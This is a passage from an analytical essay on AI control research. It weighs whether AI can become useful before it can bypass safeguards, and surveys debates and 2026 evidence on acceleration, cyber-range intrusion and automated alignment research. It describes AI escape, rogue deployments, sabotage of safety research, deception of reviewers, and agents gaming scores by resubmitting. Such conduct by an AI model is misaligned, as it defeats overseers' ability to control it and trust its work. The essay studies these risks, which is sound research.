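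Aguirre allows that a technical route to controlled superintelligence might exist in theory. Developers would have to use formally verified systems, take extreme care and expand the systems' capabilities gradually. That possibility is inconsistent with the claim that no barrier could ever affect a superintelligence. But Aguirre thinks such a route would require a near-complete reversal of current priorities and practices, so he does not expect developers to take it on their present course.

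His argument about competition also applies to much simpler gates. Companies are racing one another and have economic reasons to delegate more decisions to AI, which makes strong safeguards harder to maintain. If the research company's gate delays valuable work while a competitor's agent runs without one, managers may raise the payment limit or approve whole classes of DNA orders in advance. The gate could then become ineffective before any agent is capable enough to defeat it.

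## Whether AI can be useful enough while safeguards still hold

The control agenda can succeed even if barriers do little against a strongly superhuman agent, because its goal is to get enough work out of weaker systems before anyone builds such an agent. This requires AI to become useful enough before it can defeat its safeguards. AI safety researchers disagree about whether that will happen.

### Two thresholds

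The usefulness threshold is the capability at which an AI system, working under its safeguards, can greatly reduce the danger from later systems. The bypass threshold is the capability at which it can get past those safeguards and cause a catastrophe. The strategy can work only if the usefulness threshold is lower. Otherwise, a company that keeps building more capable systems until one is useful enough will already be running a system that its safeguards cannot stop.

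Safeguards affect both thresholds, so a new safeguard widens the range between them only if it raises the bypass threshold by more than it raises the usefulness threshold. On an invented capability scale, the research company's agent becomes useful enough at 60 and can bypass the safeguards at 80. The company then has its experts review more of the agent's actions, which raises the bypass threshold to 90. The agent also gets less done, so it must be more capable to be useful enough, and the usefulness threshold rises to 65. The range grows from 20 points to 25. If the company instead forbade the agent to run any code, the bypass threshold might rise to 95 and the usefulness threshold to 100, leaving no range in which the agent is useful enough and the safeguards still hold.

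Redwood Research expects developers to notice this trade-off before their safeguards fail outright. As models improve, keeping them equally safe would take increasingly heavy restrictions, until the AI was usable only for narrow jobs such as pure mathematics or code that comes with a proof. But if developers' testers were worse than the AI at finding attacks, developers might cross the bypass threshold without noticing.

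### Carlsmith's sweet spot

Carlsmith calls the range between these thresholds the "sweet spot". Its upper limit depends on "our countermeasures", so a model that is inside the sweet spot at a careful company could be beyond it at a careless one.

Some countermeasures can be outside the company. Carlsmith distinguishes an AI's local environment, the conditions in which its developer runs it, from the broader environment, the rest of the world. Defences in the broader environment can widen the sweet spot without making the AI much less useful. For example, if every DNA supplier screened its orders, an agent at any company would find it harder to obtain a dangerous sequence but could do most of its research as before.

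Carlsmith thinks it may be possible to keep roughly human-level systems in the sweet spot while they help improve the situation, and he calls this one of humanity's most promising paths. But he also doubts that people will clearly benefit from the sweet spot, "especially not, for long". If capability doubles every few months, systems will soon pass through even a wide sweet spot.

### The objection that no such range exists

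In an objection to Redwood Research, one critic argued that no AI system is ever both useful enough and controllable. The critic reasoned that a system is either too weak to end the period of danger, so controlling it achieves little, or strong enough to subvert the tests of its safeguards.

Redwood replied that to make research and development about thirty times faster, AI would have to do nearly all the key research tasks on its own, including thinking of ideas, running experiments, explaining results and deciding what to try next. The combined system would be about as broadly capable as a quite good human researcher, but its AIs might think 5 to 100 times faster than people, and the company would run very many of them at once. Some of the ideas might come from fairly weak models searching through many candidates. Much of the usefulness would therefore come from speed and numbers, so the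 system would not need to be far cleverer than a good scientist.

Amdahl's law, a formula from computer engineering, gives an idea of how much of the research AI would have to take over. If AI speeds up a share f of the work by a factor s, and the rest takes as long as before, the whole becomes

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

times as fast. If f is 90 per cent, the whole can never become more than ten times as fast, however large s is. A thirtyfold gain requires AI to speed up more than 96.7 per cent of the work.

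Redwood at first thought that people might still supply the high-level ideas in machine-learning research while AI quickly turned them into experiments. The objection was that a paper's worth of progress would then take six days instead of about six months, and researchers would struggle to come up with good enough ideas that often. Redwood agreed that this made the arrangement less plausible. AI that chooses and plans its own experiments is probably harder to control than AI that only carries out other people's ideas. If AI has to do this planning to be useful, the usefulness threshold is closer to the bypass threshold.

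Computing power could also limit the gain, since experiments need chips as well as researchers. Redwood thinks extra labour can save computing power, such as by testing ideas on small models first. Its critic doubted that this could save enough for a thirtyfold gain, and neither side had measurements to settle the question.

Redwood's reply is a good answer to the claim that only a superintelligence could be useful enough. It is less convincing on whether safeguards would hold, because many fast, competent researchers could also use their speed and numbers to look for ways around them.

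### Rogero's rejoinder

Joe Rogero (2025) argues in *We won't get AIs smart enough to solve alignment but too dumb to rebel* that a system capable enough to solve alignment but not to rebel successfully would be an unstable equilibrium at best, and perhaps impossible. He was responding to a thought experiment by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research about well-aligned AI systems that outperform the top human experts in AI research, safety research and philosophy.

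Rogero thinks AI systems capable of solving alignment might already be able to take over the world, given the speed of current AI and the number of copies in use. He also expects them to work out that their aims differ from human values, since they would spend years of subjective time studying what motivates AI. He is more than 90 per cent confident that AI able to solve alignment would also be able to ask why it should. He thinks weaker systems wouldn't help either, because they would say they were stuck, make no visible progress, or be confidently wrong and mislead the people relying on them.

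Rogero adds that even if the right level of capability exists, the leading companies would go straight past it to build more capable AI. Anthropic's recent pace gives this some support. The Indian Express reports that the company finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026, during which time its chief executive publicly called for the industry to slow down.

Rogero gives a 2 per cent chance that companies will find and maintain a level at which AI can solve alignment but does not notice and act on its own misalignment. Shlegeris replied that Rogero had misunderstood the control agenda, which aims to get useful work even from AI that may know it is misaligned. Rogero's estimate therefore does not apply to Carlsmith's sweet spot, which depends on what an AI can do rather than what it knows about itself. Rogero answered that he also expects any AI able to solve alignment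 to be able to escape control, but he left the detailed argument for later.

Greenblatt concedes more, agreeing that systems like those in his example would be a serious threat and that it would be hard to control them and still get productive work from them. He also does not claim that people could hand over all safety research to AI that is too weak to rebel. Once people defer to AI on that work, he says, it could take over "almost by definition". But he thinks weaker, controlled systems could do a lot of useful work before then, including helping people align the somewhat more capable systems that would later be given the research.

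Rogero and Greenblatt therefore mean different things by "useful enough". Rogero means AI that solves alignment. Greenblatt sets a lower threshold, because the AI only has to help people make its immediate successors trustworthy enough to continue the work. This widens the range of capability in which AI is useful enough and safeguards still hold. But Greenblatt's plan works only if partial progress on alignment makes the next system safer, and Rogero doubts that it does.

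Simon Lermen, commenting on Rogero's essay, compares alignment to an excavation. If the ground is all sand, many ordinary workers can dig it out. If there is bedrock underneath, no amount of ordinary work is enough, and someone needs a breakthrough. Redwood's fast, numerous and fairly good researchers would be much better suited to sand. Lermen thinks bedrock is more likely, which would make the sweet spot smaller "if it exists", but nobody yet knows which kind of problem alignment is.

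### Uneven abilities

Placing both thresholds on one scale ignores how uneven an agent's abilities can be. Suppose the research company can choose between two agents of similar overall ability. One is an excellent biologist but poor at breaking into computers and misleading people, so the company could get valuable research from it while the gates still held. The other finds software flaws better than any expert but has few good ideas about biology or alignment. It might bypass the gates long before it was useful enough to justify the risk.

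Uneven abilities can narrow the range because research needs many skills at once, while a bypass may need only one route that works. An agent that writes excellent code but cannot tell which experiments are worth running still needs a person to choose them, yet its coding skill may already be enough to get past the safeguards.

In the worst case, one skill needed for research lags so far behind the others that, by the time it is good enough, the AI is wildly superhuman overall. Greenblatt thinks this probably won't happen, especially if developers deliberately work on the lagging skills. People can also fill some of the gaps, but if the argument about six-day papers is right, relying on them would limit how much the research could speed up.

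A catastrophe usually takes several steps too. An agent might have to break into a system, go unnoticed and then use its access to cause large-scale harm. If it is bad at any one of these, it can't cause a catastrophe that way. An agent that is superhuman at breaking into systems may still fail because it cannot do the necessary laboratory work or deceive the suppliers of materials.

Carlsmith considers it clearly important to control which abilities an AI has, for systems short of superintelligence. Developers could predict from smaller models which skills a new one will acquire, or try to remove dangerous knowledge after training. They might then be able to deliberately produce an agent like the biologist. How far this can go depends on whether the skills that make AI useful are separate from those that make it dangerous.

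### How useful AI was in late 2026

Most of the available figures describe research at Anthropic. The company published some of them in *When AI builds itself* and in a September announcement, which Campbell (2026) covered in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides an outside estimate based on an 11-week investigation.

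| Measure | Figure | Who produced it |
|---|---|---|
| Code that a typical engineer merges per day, second quarter of 2026 | 8 times the 2024 level | Anthropic, self-reported |
| Share of AI research and development that Claude "leads" | 26% | Anthropic, self-reported |
| Staff productivity with the best internal model | About 12 times the level without AI | Anthropic's staff, self-reported to METR |
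| Growth of Anthropic's capability index since October 2025 | 1.9 times the earlier rate | METR, using Anthropic's data |

The self-reported figures are weak evidence of how much faster research is going. Anthropic says the eightfold increase in code almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures quantity, not quality. The staff productivity figure comes from informal polls and interviews.

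METR's estimate is more relevant to the argument, but it is also uncertain. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. METR tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

A twelvefold gain for individuals can mean a much smaller gain overall. By Amdahl's law, if staff work 12 times as fast on 52 per cent of the research and no faster on the rest, the research as a whole goes about 1.9 times as fast. The staff may also have overestimated their own productivity. Even a true twelvefold gain on every task would fall well short of Redwood's thirtyfold.

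People also still direct the work. METR concluded that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own, but that the pace could increase further, according to a statement by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). METR saw no sign of significant bottlenecks that would prevent this, though Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

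The acceleration surprised several specialists. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up research by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. Mowshowitz says a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI designs its own successors, less than a year away, but he allows that the estimates could be wrong or that bottlenecks could appear.

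There is less public evidence about OpenAI. The Indian Express quotes the company as "making strong progress" towards an AI researcher by March 2028, but this is a statement about a target, not a measurement. Naam cites OpenAI's data on its own research tasks, which is also self-reported and shows much slower progress than METR's time horizons.

These figures mostly concern how quickly AI helps a company build more capable AI. None of them directly measures how useful AI is for reducing danger, which is what the control agenda's usefulness threshold concerns. If AI speeds up capability research more than safety research, it could bring the bypass threshold closer without providing the needed help. It is also unclear whether people could trust the safety work that AI produced.

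### How close AI was to bypassing safeguards

The most recent evidence about intrusion comes from AISI's cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for testing how well AI carries out attacks. Earlier in 2026, GPT-5.5 completed a range called The Last Ones in 2 of 10 attempts, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The range simulates a small, weakly defended company network, and only Claude Mythos Preview had completed it before.

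In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) described results on a much harder range, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never completed it. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, after an unrelated fault cut short its twelfth run.

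A model with a true success rate of 78 per cent would succeed in all twelve of twelve runs about one time in twenty, so this result does not prove that a model always succeeds. Even so, the change from no successes to success in every completed run is large, and it happened between models from the same company.

The test conditions favoured the attacker. AISI had disabled the models' own safeguards against cyber misuse, and a configuration mistake gave the Astra models more initial access than AISI intended. Zorz (2026) explains in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that the network also had automated protection but no people or AI systems responding to attacks. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, said that the results do not prove AI can reliably compromise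 any hardened organisation. They are also not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team, because the test did not include one.

Other features of the test may have made the models look weaker than they are. AISI called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). A larger budget, better supporting software or a person guiding the model might improve the results. AISI had warned in July that lower-budget tests could understate what models can do, according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026).

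The Astra results also suggest that the research company may find it hard to get an agent that is excellent at computer science but poor at intrusion. AISI observed the models forming hypotheses, designing experiments and combining what they learned, which it had not seen on its earlier ranges. Redwood's thirtyfold speed-up would need AI that does the same things in research. Expertise in biology may be easier to separate from skill at intrusion, so an agent for laboratory research has a better chance of being useful while the gates hold.

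Breaking into a network is only part of a bypass that leads to catastrophe. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which bears more directly on control, examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It found it plausible that these companies' own agents could set up a small "rogue deployment", in which agents work autonomously and no human knows about it, and that they might have reasons to try. Starting one is much easier than keeping it going or using it to cause a catastrophe. But together with the real intrusions by AI agents in 2026, the finding suggests that agents may already be able to bypass some safeguards.

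Nobody has published measurements of one model, under one set of safeguards, against both thresholds. The available measurements also use different units, so comparing a 1.9-fold acceleration with a 100 per cent completion rate cannot show which threshold AI will reach first. The thirtyfold version of the strategy still looks difficult, because the measured speed-up is far below thirtyfold and AI can already break into a hardened network that nobody is monitoring. Greenblatt's more modest version has better prospects, because AI is already speeding up some research and nobody has shown that it can evade a capable security team. The research company would then have to put the agent to work on safety now and keep people monitoring the safeguards while it works.

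## What delay is worth if most of the danger comes later

On the decisive-window reading, the research company's gate can matter even if it holds for only eighteen months, because people could use that time to make the next agent safe. The value of that time depends on how much of the danger comes from the early agent and whether the work done with its help makes later agents less dangerous.

### The control agenda's strategy

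Defenders of the control agenda worry that an early AI system might escape, for instance by copying its weights to computers outside the company, or sabotage the research that people give it. Shlegeris also suggests that escaped AI might push developers into building a superintelligence they cannot control, when they would otherwise have waited. The control agenda aims to prevent escape and sabotage so that people can use the AI's work to make later systems safe.

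This arrangement can only be temporary, as Carlsmith argues in *Controlling the options AIs can pursue* (2025). He thinks developers have to get good at shaping AI systems' aims before anyone builds a superintelligence. They would then have AI help they could trust, including help with strengthening the safeguards on later systems.

In a comment under *The Case Against AI Control Research*, one defender of control describes an "exit plan" of building AI that is short of superintelligence but trustworthy and capable enough to replace every human safety researcher. This immediate goal is more modest than aligning a superintelligence. Redwood Research also recommends that companies hold off on wildly superintelligent AI for as long as weaker AI can solve the critical problems. The strategy therefore depends on companies' willingness to wait as well as on their safeguards.

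### Wentworth's objection

In *The Case Against AI Control Research* (January 2025), the alignment researcher John Wentworth argues that control research deals only with deliberate deception in early transformative AI, which he considers a small part of the total danger. He thinks most of the risk of extinction or permanent disempowerment comes from stronger systems built later.

Wentworth begins with a simplified two-stage model: early transformative AI, then superintelligence. In this model, superintelligence is extremely dangerous unless people first solve some hard technical problems. The main hope for early AI is that it will help solve them, so the most important way it can fail is by giving people a wrong solution. Wentworth thinks 2 to 20 per cent is a sensible range for the chance that early AI schemes successfully, but he doesn't think most of the danger comes from such scheming.

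The failure he expects is "slop", meaning poor work that looks fine at first glance. It would happen roughly like this:

1. A company asks its early transformative AI how to align a superintelligence.
2. The AI gives a plausible answer that is wrong.
3. The company's researchers cannot test the answer on a superintelligence without risking everyone's lives, and all their experience is with weaker systems. They accept it.
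4. The company builds the superintelligence and discovers the mistake too late, if at all.

In this scenario, safety work can fail without anyone scheming. A sycophantic AI might produce clever arguments for the researchers' favourite ideas. If they asked it to criticise its own proposal, it might give them reassuring arguments with a subtle flaw, because convincing them is easier than solving the problem. A test that correctly showed the AI was not scheming would not help, since an honest AI can be wrong. Managers might also want safety work only for show, or simplify a sound solution until it no longer works.

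One commenter asked why an AI that made real breakthroughs in physics or biology would produce slop about alignment. Wentworth answered that people can check those breakthroughs much more easily. Where checking is hard, evaluators have predictable biases, and an answer that appeals to those biases can score better than a good one. Training then rewards the AI for producing such answers. If he is right, even a superb record in mathematics is little evidence that the company can trust the same AI's alignment research.

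Wentworth also doubts that lessons from early AI will apply to stronger systems. He imagines a future AI whose reasoning resembles the written record of an entire simulated society. People could read only a tiny part of it. Some members of the society would probably discuss deception even if the AI as a whole was well aligned. What they wrote might have little to do with what the AI did, just as a charity can talk constantly about poverty without reducing it. A method that works on today's short records of reasoning might be useless on such a system.

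Adding more stages to the model does not remove the problem. The last generation of AI before superintelligence has to work out how to align it. The generation before that has to get its successor to actually do this work, which is harder than keeping it from causing harm, and so on back to the people who start the chain. To use invented figures, if there were five handovers and each had an independent 80 per cent chance of working, the whole chain would have about a 33 per cent chance of working.

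*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) develops a similar objection that does not involve sabotage. It warns of undetected systematic errors, which would leave people confident in a solution that does not work. If AI research openly failed to find a solution, people would at least know that they had none. Alignment research includes vague tasks that are hard to supervise, so the people and the AI systems checking the results may miss the same errors.

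### Shlegeris's reply and what remains open

Shlegeris replied that *The Case Against AI Control Research* describes the main limits of control reasonably well, but does not show that control deserves less than, say, 20 per cent of all safety research effort. He thinks stopping early, scheming AI from escaping or massively sabotaging research is clearly good, and that anyone who would ignore the problem bears part of the burden of proof. He admits he has not justified in detail a numerical estimate of its importance, because this would require complicated forecasts of AI development.

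He also defines control more broadly than Wentworth does, to include getting useful research out of scheming AI, and he hopes to do more work on this. He treats getting useful research out of honest AI as a separate problem, which he also wants people to study. He adds that slop is probably much harder to deal with if the AI is scheming. This is a good point, because a scheming AI could put its mistakes where reviewers are least likely to look, while an honest AI's mistakes might turn up anywhere.

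Shlegeris and Wentworth disagree about how easily people could catch an AI's deliberate errors. Shlegeris thinks well-tuned basic checks would make it hard for an AI to lie consistently about a difficult question. Wentworth replies that the AI could present a mistake that people naturally make, or repeat a view that most experts wrongly hold, and a check for consistency would then find nothing wrong. He thinks solving this problem takes more than the simplest checks, but he does not claim that it is very hard.

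About eight months later, Wentworth wrote that he and Shlegeris had found their main disagreement but had not debated it. Wentworth expects scheming in early AI to be either unlikely or easy to fix compared with other problems, and Shlegeris expects the opposite. Wentworth's reasons, given in the comments, include that AI systems might not scheme by default or might fail to cooperate with each other. Reading an AI's written reasoning might also still work well enough, and the critical systems might arrive before there are huge numbers of very capable ones.

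Any of these could turn out to be true, but Wentworth does not show that they are likely. METR's finding about rogue deployments inside AI companies counts somewhat against him because it makes the problem harder to dismiss, but it does not show that deliberate sabotage will do more damage than honest mistakes.

### A model with two stages

One commenter tried to settle the matter with invented numbers. Let a be the risk of catastrophe in the first stage, and b the risk in the second stage for people who survive the first. The chance of surviving both is

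(1 − a)(1 − b).

If the first risk is 10 per cent and the second is 99 per cent, the chance of survival is 0.9 × 0.01, or 0.9 per cent. The commenter supposes that spending an extra billion dollars on control would halve the first risk, raising the chance of survival to 0.95 per cent. Spending the same money on alignment would lower the second risk to 98 per cent, raising the chance of survival to 1.8 per cent.

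The commenter concluded that alignment and control both deserve billions, because even a small increase in the chance of survival is worth that much. This fairly answers anyone who thinks control is worthless. But alignment adds 0.9 percentage points to that chance and control only 0.05, which supports Wentworth's view that alignment should come first.

Control looks better if the later danger is smaller. If the second risk, b, is 30 per cent, the chance of survival starts at 63 per cent. Halving the first risk raises it to 66.5 per cent, while taking one percentage point off the second raises it only to 63.9 per cent. But one point is arbitrary. The commenter had assumed that a billion dollars roughly doubles the odds of surviving whichever stage it is spent on. Doubling the odds of surviving the second stage lowers b to 17.6 per cent and raises overall survival to 74.1 per cent, so alignment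 again helps more than control.

If the two stages are separate, control has a limited effect whatever the value of b. Halving a 10 per cent first-stage risk multiplies the chance of survival by 0.95/0.9, or about 1.06, and removing that risk would multiply the chance by only 1.11.

The result changes if success in the first stage also makes the second stage safer. Suppose spending the money on control halves the first risk to 5 per cent and lowers the second to 97 per cent. The chance of survival is then 0.95 × 0.03, or 2.85 per cent, which is higher than if the money were spent on alignment.

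| Case | First-stage risk | Second-stage risk | Chance of surviving both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10% | 99% | 0.9% |
| Control, stages separate | 5% | 99% | 0.95% |
| Alignment | 10% | 98% | 1.8% |
| Control, stages linked | 5% | 97% | 2.85% |
| Starting point, smaller later danger | 10% | 30% | 63% |
| Control, stages separate | 5% | 30% | 66.5% |
| Alignment, one point off the risk | 10% | 29% | 63.9% |
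| Alignment, odds of survival doubled | 10% | 17.6% | 74.1% |

In the version with a 99 per cent second risk, control does better than alignment if it lowers that risk even slightly, to below about 98.1 per cent. But if the extra control somehow raised the second risk to 99.1 per cent, the chance of survival would fall to 0.86 per cent, slightly worse than with no extra control. The dispute between Wentworth and Shlegeris therefore depends mostly on whether control in the first stage changes the danger in the second, and by how much.

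To create such a link, control has to put the people who survive the first stage in a better position when the second begins. It might do this by preventing sabotage of their safety research, or by letting them use AI for research that would otherwise be too risky. Surviving the first stage is not enough, because b is the danger to people who have already survived it.

Suppose early AI secretly sabotages safety research in half of the cases where people survive the first stage. The second risk is 99.5 per cent in those cases and 98.5 per cent in the others, which averages 99 per cent. If control prevented all the sabotage and also halved the first risk, survival would rise to about 1.4 per cent, which is well above 0.95 per cent but less than alignment achieves. For control to do better, unsabotaged research would have to reduce the second risk by more than this example assumes. Wentworth's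 argument about slop therefore also applies to the link between the two risks, since preventing sabotage is worth little if honest AI research is wrong anyway.

### Whether extra time favours safety

A commenter under *The Case Against AI Control Research* objected that companies would use any method of getting useful research out of AI to speed up work towards superintelligence at least as much as work on alignment. The gap between the two might then stay the same or grow.

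Suppose that, at today's pace, solving alignment would take 20 years and building a superintelligence would take 10. If AI makes both kinds of research ten times as fast, alignment takes two years and superintelligence takes one, so superintelligence still comes first. For alignment to finish first, AI would have to speed up alignment research by more than twice as much as capability research.

Shlegeris answered that this objection applies to almost anything that gives AI developers more options during this period, though he granted that this does not make it wrong. He thinks methods that let people get the same amount of useful work from AI more safely are a good bet in many scenarios. The commenter agreed that the objection applies widely, to most alignment plans that do not include a pause at some point.

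A narrower defence is that control against scheming adds only the work that a scheming AI would otherwise have sabotaged. If such an AI would rather sabotage safety research than capability research, control mainly helps safety. Safety research would also be easier to sabotage, because capability research has clearer measures of success and people would be more likely to notice poor work. But an early AI might have reason to fear a superintelligence that did not share its aims, so it might prefer to slow capability research. Nobody in the discussion had a convincing argument about which motive would be more common.

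Capability research has clearer measures of success than safety research, which makes sabotage harder but also helps honest AI do the work well. Capability research could therefore advance faster. In that case, control would protect safety research from sabotage but would not enable it to keep pace.

The calculation with 20 and 10 years gives one reason for optimism. Without AI help, people would have to delay superintelligence by ten years for alignment to catch up. If AI makes both kinds of research ten times as fast, a one-year delay is enough, as long as safety research continues at full speed during it. AI that speeds up both equally would not put safety ahead, but the shorter delay could be easier to accept.

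### Restraining development in the meantime

In a later essay on slowing AI development, Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in his own name, argues that time matters even if AI does most or all of the alignment research. He would prefer rules that apply again at each new level of capability, so that developers move to the next level only when they can meet its safety standard, rather than a single long pause followed by a return to the race. Alignment research, including research done by AI, would continue throughout. This would be hard to arrange because people would have to permit experiments on advanced AI without letting the same work advance capabilities.

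Delay does harm even if everybody keeps to the rules, because people die each year of causes that a safe superintelligence might prevent, and civilisation faces other dangers, such as nuclear war. Carlsmith uses a death rate of 0.75 per cent a year and a 0.1 per cent yearly risk of existential catastrophe from causes other than AI. On these figures, delay is worthwhile if each year of it lowers the risk from misaligned AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. He thinks achieving that reduction would be quite easy for a few years, though perhaps not for decades.

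He compares this with a 2026 analysis by Nick Bostrom, which counts only the interests of people alive today and generally favours a delay of a few years at most. In Bostrom's analysis, the case for delay depends on how fast the risk falls during it, and a very high starting risk does not by itself justify a long delay. If AI mostly produced slop about alignment, an extra year would lower the risk very little, so the case for that year would be weaker.

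A company that is ahead of its competitors can slow down by itself, which Carlsmith calls "burning a lead", but it gains only as much time as its lead. Longer delays require regulation, and eventually cooperation between countries. Carlsmith is fairly pessimistic about domestic regulation and more so about international agreements.

He does argue that the incentives may be better than people assume. In his example, the risk of extinction is 50 per cent if your country builds a superintelligence first, 60 per cent if your rival does, and 10 per cent if neither rushes. If your rival is rushing, you have a reason to rush too. If your rival is waiting, rushing would raise the risk from 10 to 50 per cent, so you would probably do better to wait as well. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, in which cooperation can last as long as each side expects the other to cooperate. In a prisoner's dilemma,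 by contrast, each side does better by defecting whatever the other does.

The example depends on both governments believing numbers like these, because a government that thought the danger was imaginary would rush anyway. Carlsmith also worries that international restraint could concentrate power in too few hands or help authoritarian governments catch up. He still thinks even limited or temporary restraint could make a significant difference, but he disagrees with people who would give up technical safety research to campaign for restraint.

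### Alignment research that AI can score

Most of these arguments depend on how good AI is at alignment research, and two studies from 2026 provide some early evidence. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested whether AI agents could find ways to train misbehaviour out of other models. The work came partly from Anthropic, and the agents ran on its model Claude Opus 4.8. The agents worked on ten known problems, including deception, sycophancy and giving in to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model to ignore its safety training.

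For each problem, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours and shared their results. Each agent repeatedly proposed a training method, used it to train a small model for about 30 minutes on a single chip, and received a score. The score measured how much of the gap between the original model's result and a perfect result the method had closed. A method that raised a test result from 60 to 80 per cent, for example, closed half the gap. The overall score was a geometric mean across several tests, so a method that made no progress on one of them scored zero overall. The evaluators also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

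The agents made progress on all ten problems. For each one, the best method also improved results on a test the agents had never seen, and selected methods still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. The improvements were partial. In two comparison runs on sycophancy, the full system closed 23 and 29 per cent of the gap to a perfect score.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 researchers with experience in AI safety for ideas, giving each up to eight hours. The researchers covered seven of the ten problems, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, compared with $150 an hour for a researcher. But the researchers could not test and improve their ideas, and the agents' best result was the highest of roughly 150 attempts. The highest of many noisy scores is usually somewhat too high. Chen and colleagues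 therefore do not treat this as a direct comparison, and they suggest that agents could find promising methods for people to refine.

Another experiment is more directly relevant to Wentworth's chain of generations, because a slightly weaker model worked on a slightly stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of Anthropic's alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the early version scored 65 per cent on an automated audit of its behaviour, compared with 72 per cent for the released version. Sonnet 5 used only about 2,400 training examples.

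This is encouraging for anyone who hopes that each generation can help align the next. But the two models were close in general ability, and Sonnet 5 was working to improve the same kind of audit score that was then reported as the result. The audit covered only the ten known problems. Chen and colleagues also did not test whether such gains would last through extensive further training on other tasks.

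Monitoring found that the agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 per cent, mostly by resubmitting the same model in the hope of getting a better score by luck. None of the methods the study reported came from these attempts. But the agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, so this is little evidence of how well the monitoring would work against a scheming agent, which is the case control research addresses.

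The biggest limitation is that the agents had automatic scores to improve, and nobody has such a score for whether a plan will align a superintelligence. Chen and colleagues also point out that some failures may have no test because nobody has seen them yet, and others may appear only after an agent has worked for days. Experiments on those would take much longer than 30 minutes. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment could therefore improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get. This concern is close to the objection about what the extra time would speed up.

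### Research that needs judgement

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, studied work that has no automatic score. They took the main research questions from two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet public. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days to answer each question, with $3,000 of model credit, additional computing credit and full web access. The original authors then reviewed its work as they would a conference submission.

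They rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering without human help, and their first ideas were similar to the authors' own. But they tested those ideas on small or artificial datasets and then presented weak negative results as real findings. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed direction afterwards. They finished with more than half of the model credit unspent.

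The agents had also asked other AI systems to review their drafts. Over dozens of rounds, these systems never recommended acceptance and identified many of the faults that the human reviewers later found. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats to their results. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software, nearly all the same failings appeared, so the software was probably not the main cause.

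Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the work, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test more papers and newer models, which may do better. The papers were about AI research in general, so the results do not measure alignment research.

Claude Opus 4.8 did well in one study and badly in the other. The tasks differed in many ways, but the contrast fits Wentworth's expectation that AI will do best where success is easy to check. The contrast does not show that time favours capabilities overall, because capability research also needs new ideas and good judgement, and agents that lack them will be less useful there too. The research company's most promising use of its eighteen months would be to have the agent work on alignment problems that people already know how to measure, while its own researchers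 look for ways to measure the rest.

The rejected papers are weaker evidence for the other half of Wentworth's argument, that people will fail to notice bad research, because both the human and AI reviewers noticed it easily. But the human reviewers had spent months answering the same questions themselves. People judging an AI's plan for aligning a superintelligence would have no answer of their own to compare it with.

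## Warnings from bypass attempts and the risk of false reassurance

A gate that an agent can bypass may still provide useful evidence about the agent. When the research company's gate refuses a dangerous DNA order, the company also learns that its agent tried to place one. Even if the gate wrongly approves the order, the company may later find the attempt in the log. It can then retrain the agent, switch it off or delay building a successor.

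### From attempt to response

A warning helps only if the agent attempts something, the company has a record of it, people understand the record, and someone with authority acts.

Some dangers never produce a bypass attempt. The wrong but plausible alignment research that Wentworth fears most would pass through every gate, because an AI that makes an honest mistake isn't trying to bypass anything. An agent might also use a supplier that has no gate, which would leave no record in the company's own log.

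A record helps only if the agent cannot alter it and somebody reads it. It can help even if it arrives later than the detection-and-response rule allows, because that rule is about stopping an attempt in progress. If the company discovers in August that its agent misled a reviewer in June, it cannot stop the June order, but it may still have time to cancel the agent's successor.

The record may also be ambiguous. A refused DNA order could be a step towards a weapon, a typing mistake, a legitimate experiment that the gate misjudged, or a shortcut the agent took to finish an assigned task. The company should respond very differently to each, but the order may look the same in every case.

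People who read the record correctly may still be unable to do much about it. A security engineer might understand a flag but have no power to stop a training run, while the executive who has that power is worried about a launch date. A pause has a definite downside, and the harm it would prevent is uncertain. Developers may be tempted to fix only the flaw that the agent used and carry on, which would leave in place whatever led the agent to use it.

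### Why most flags are false alarms

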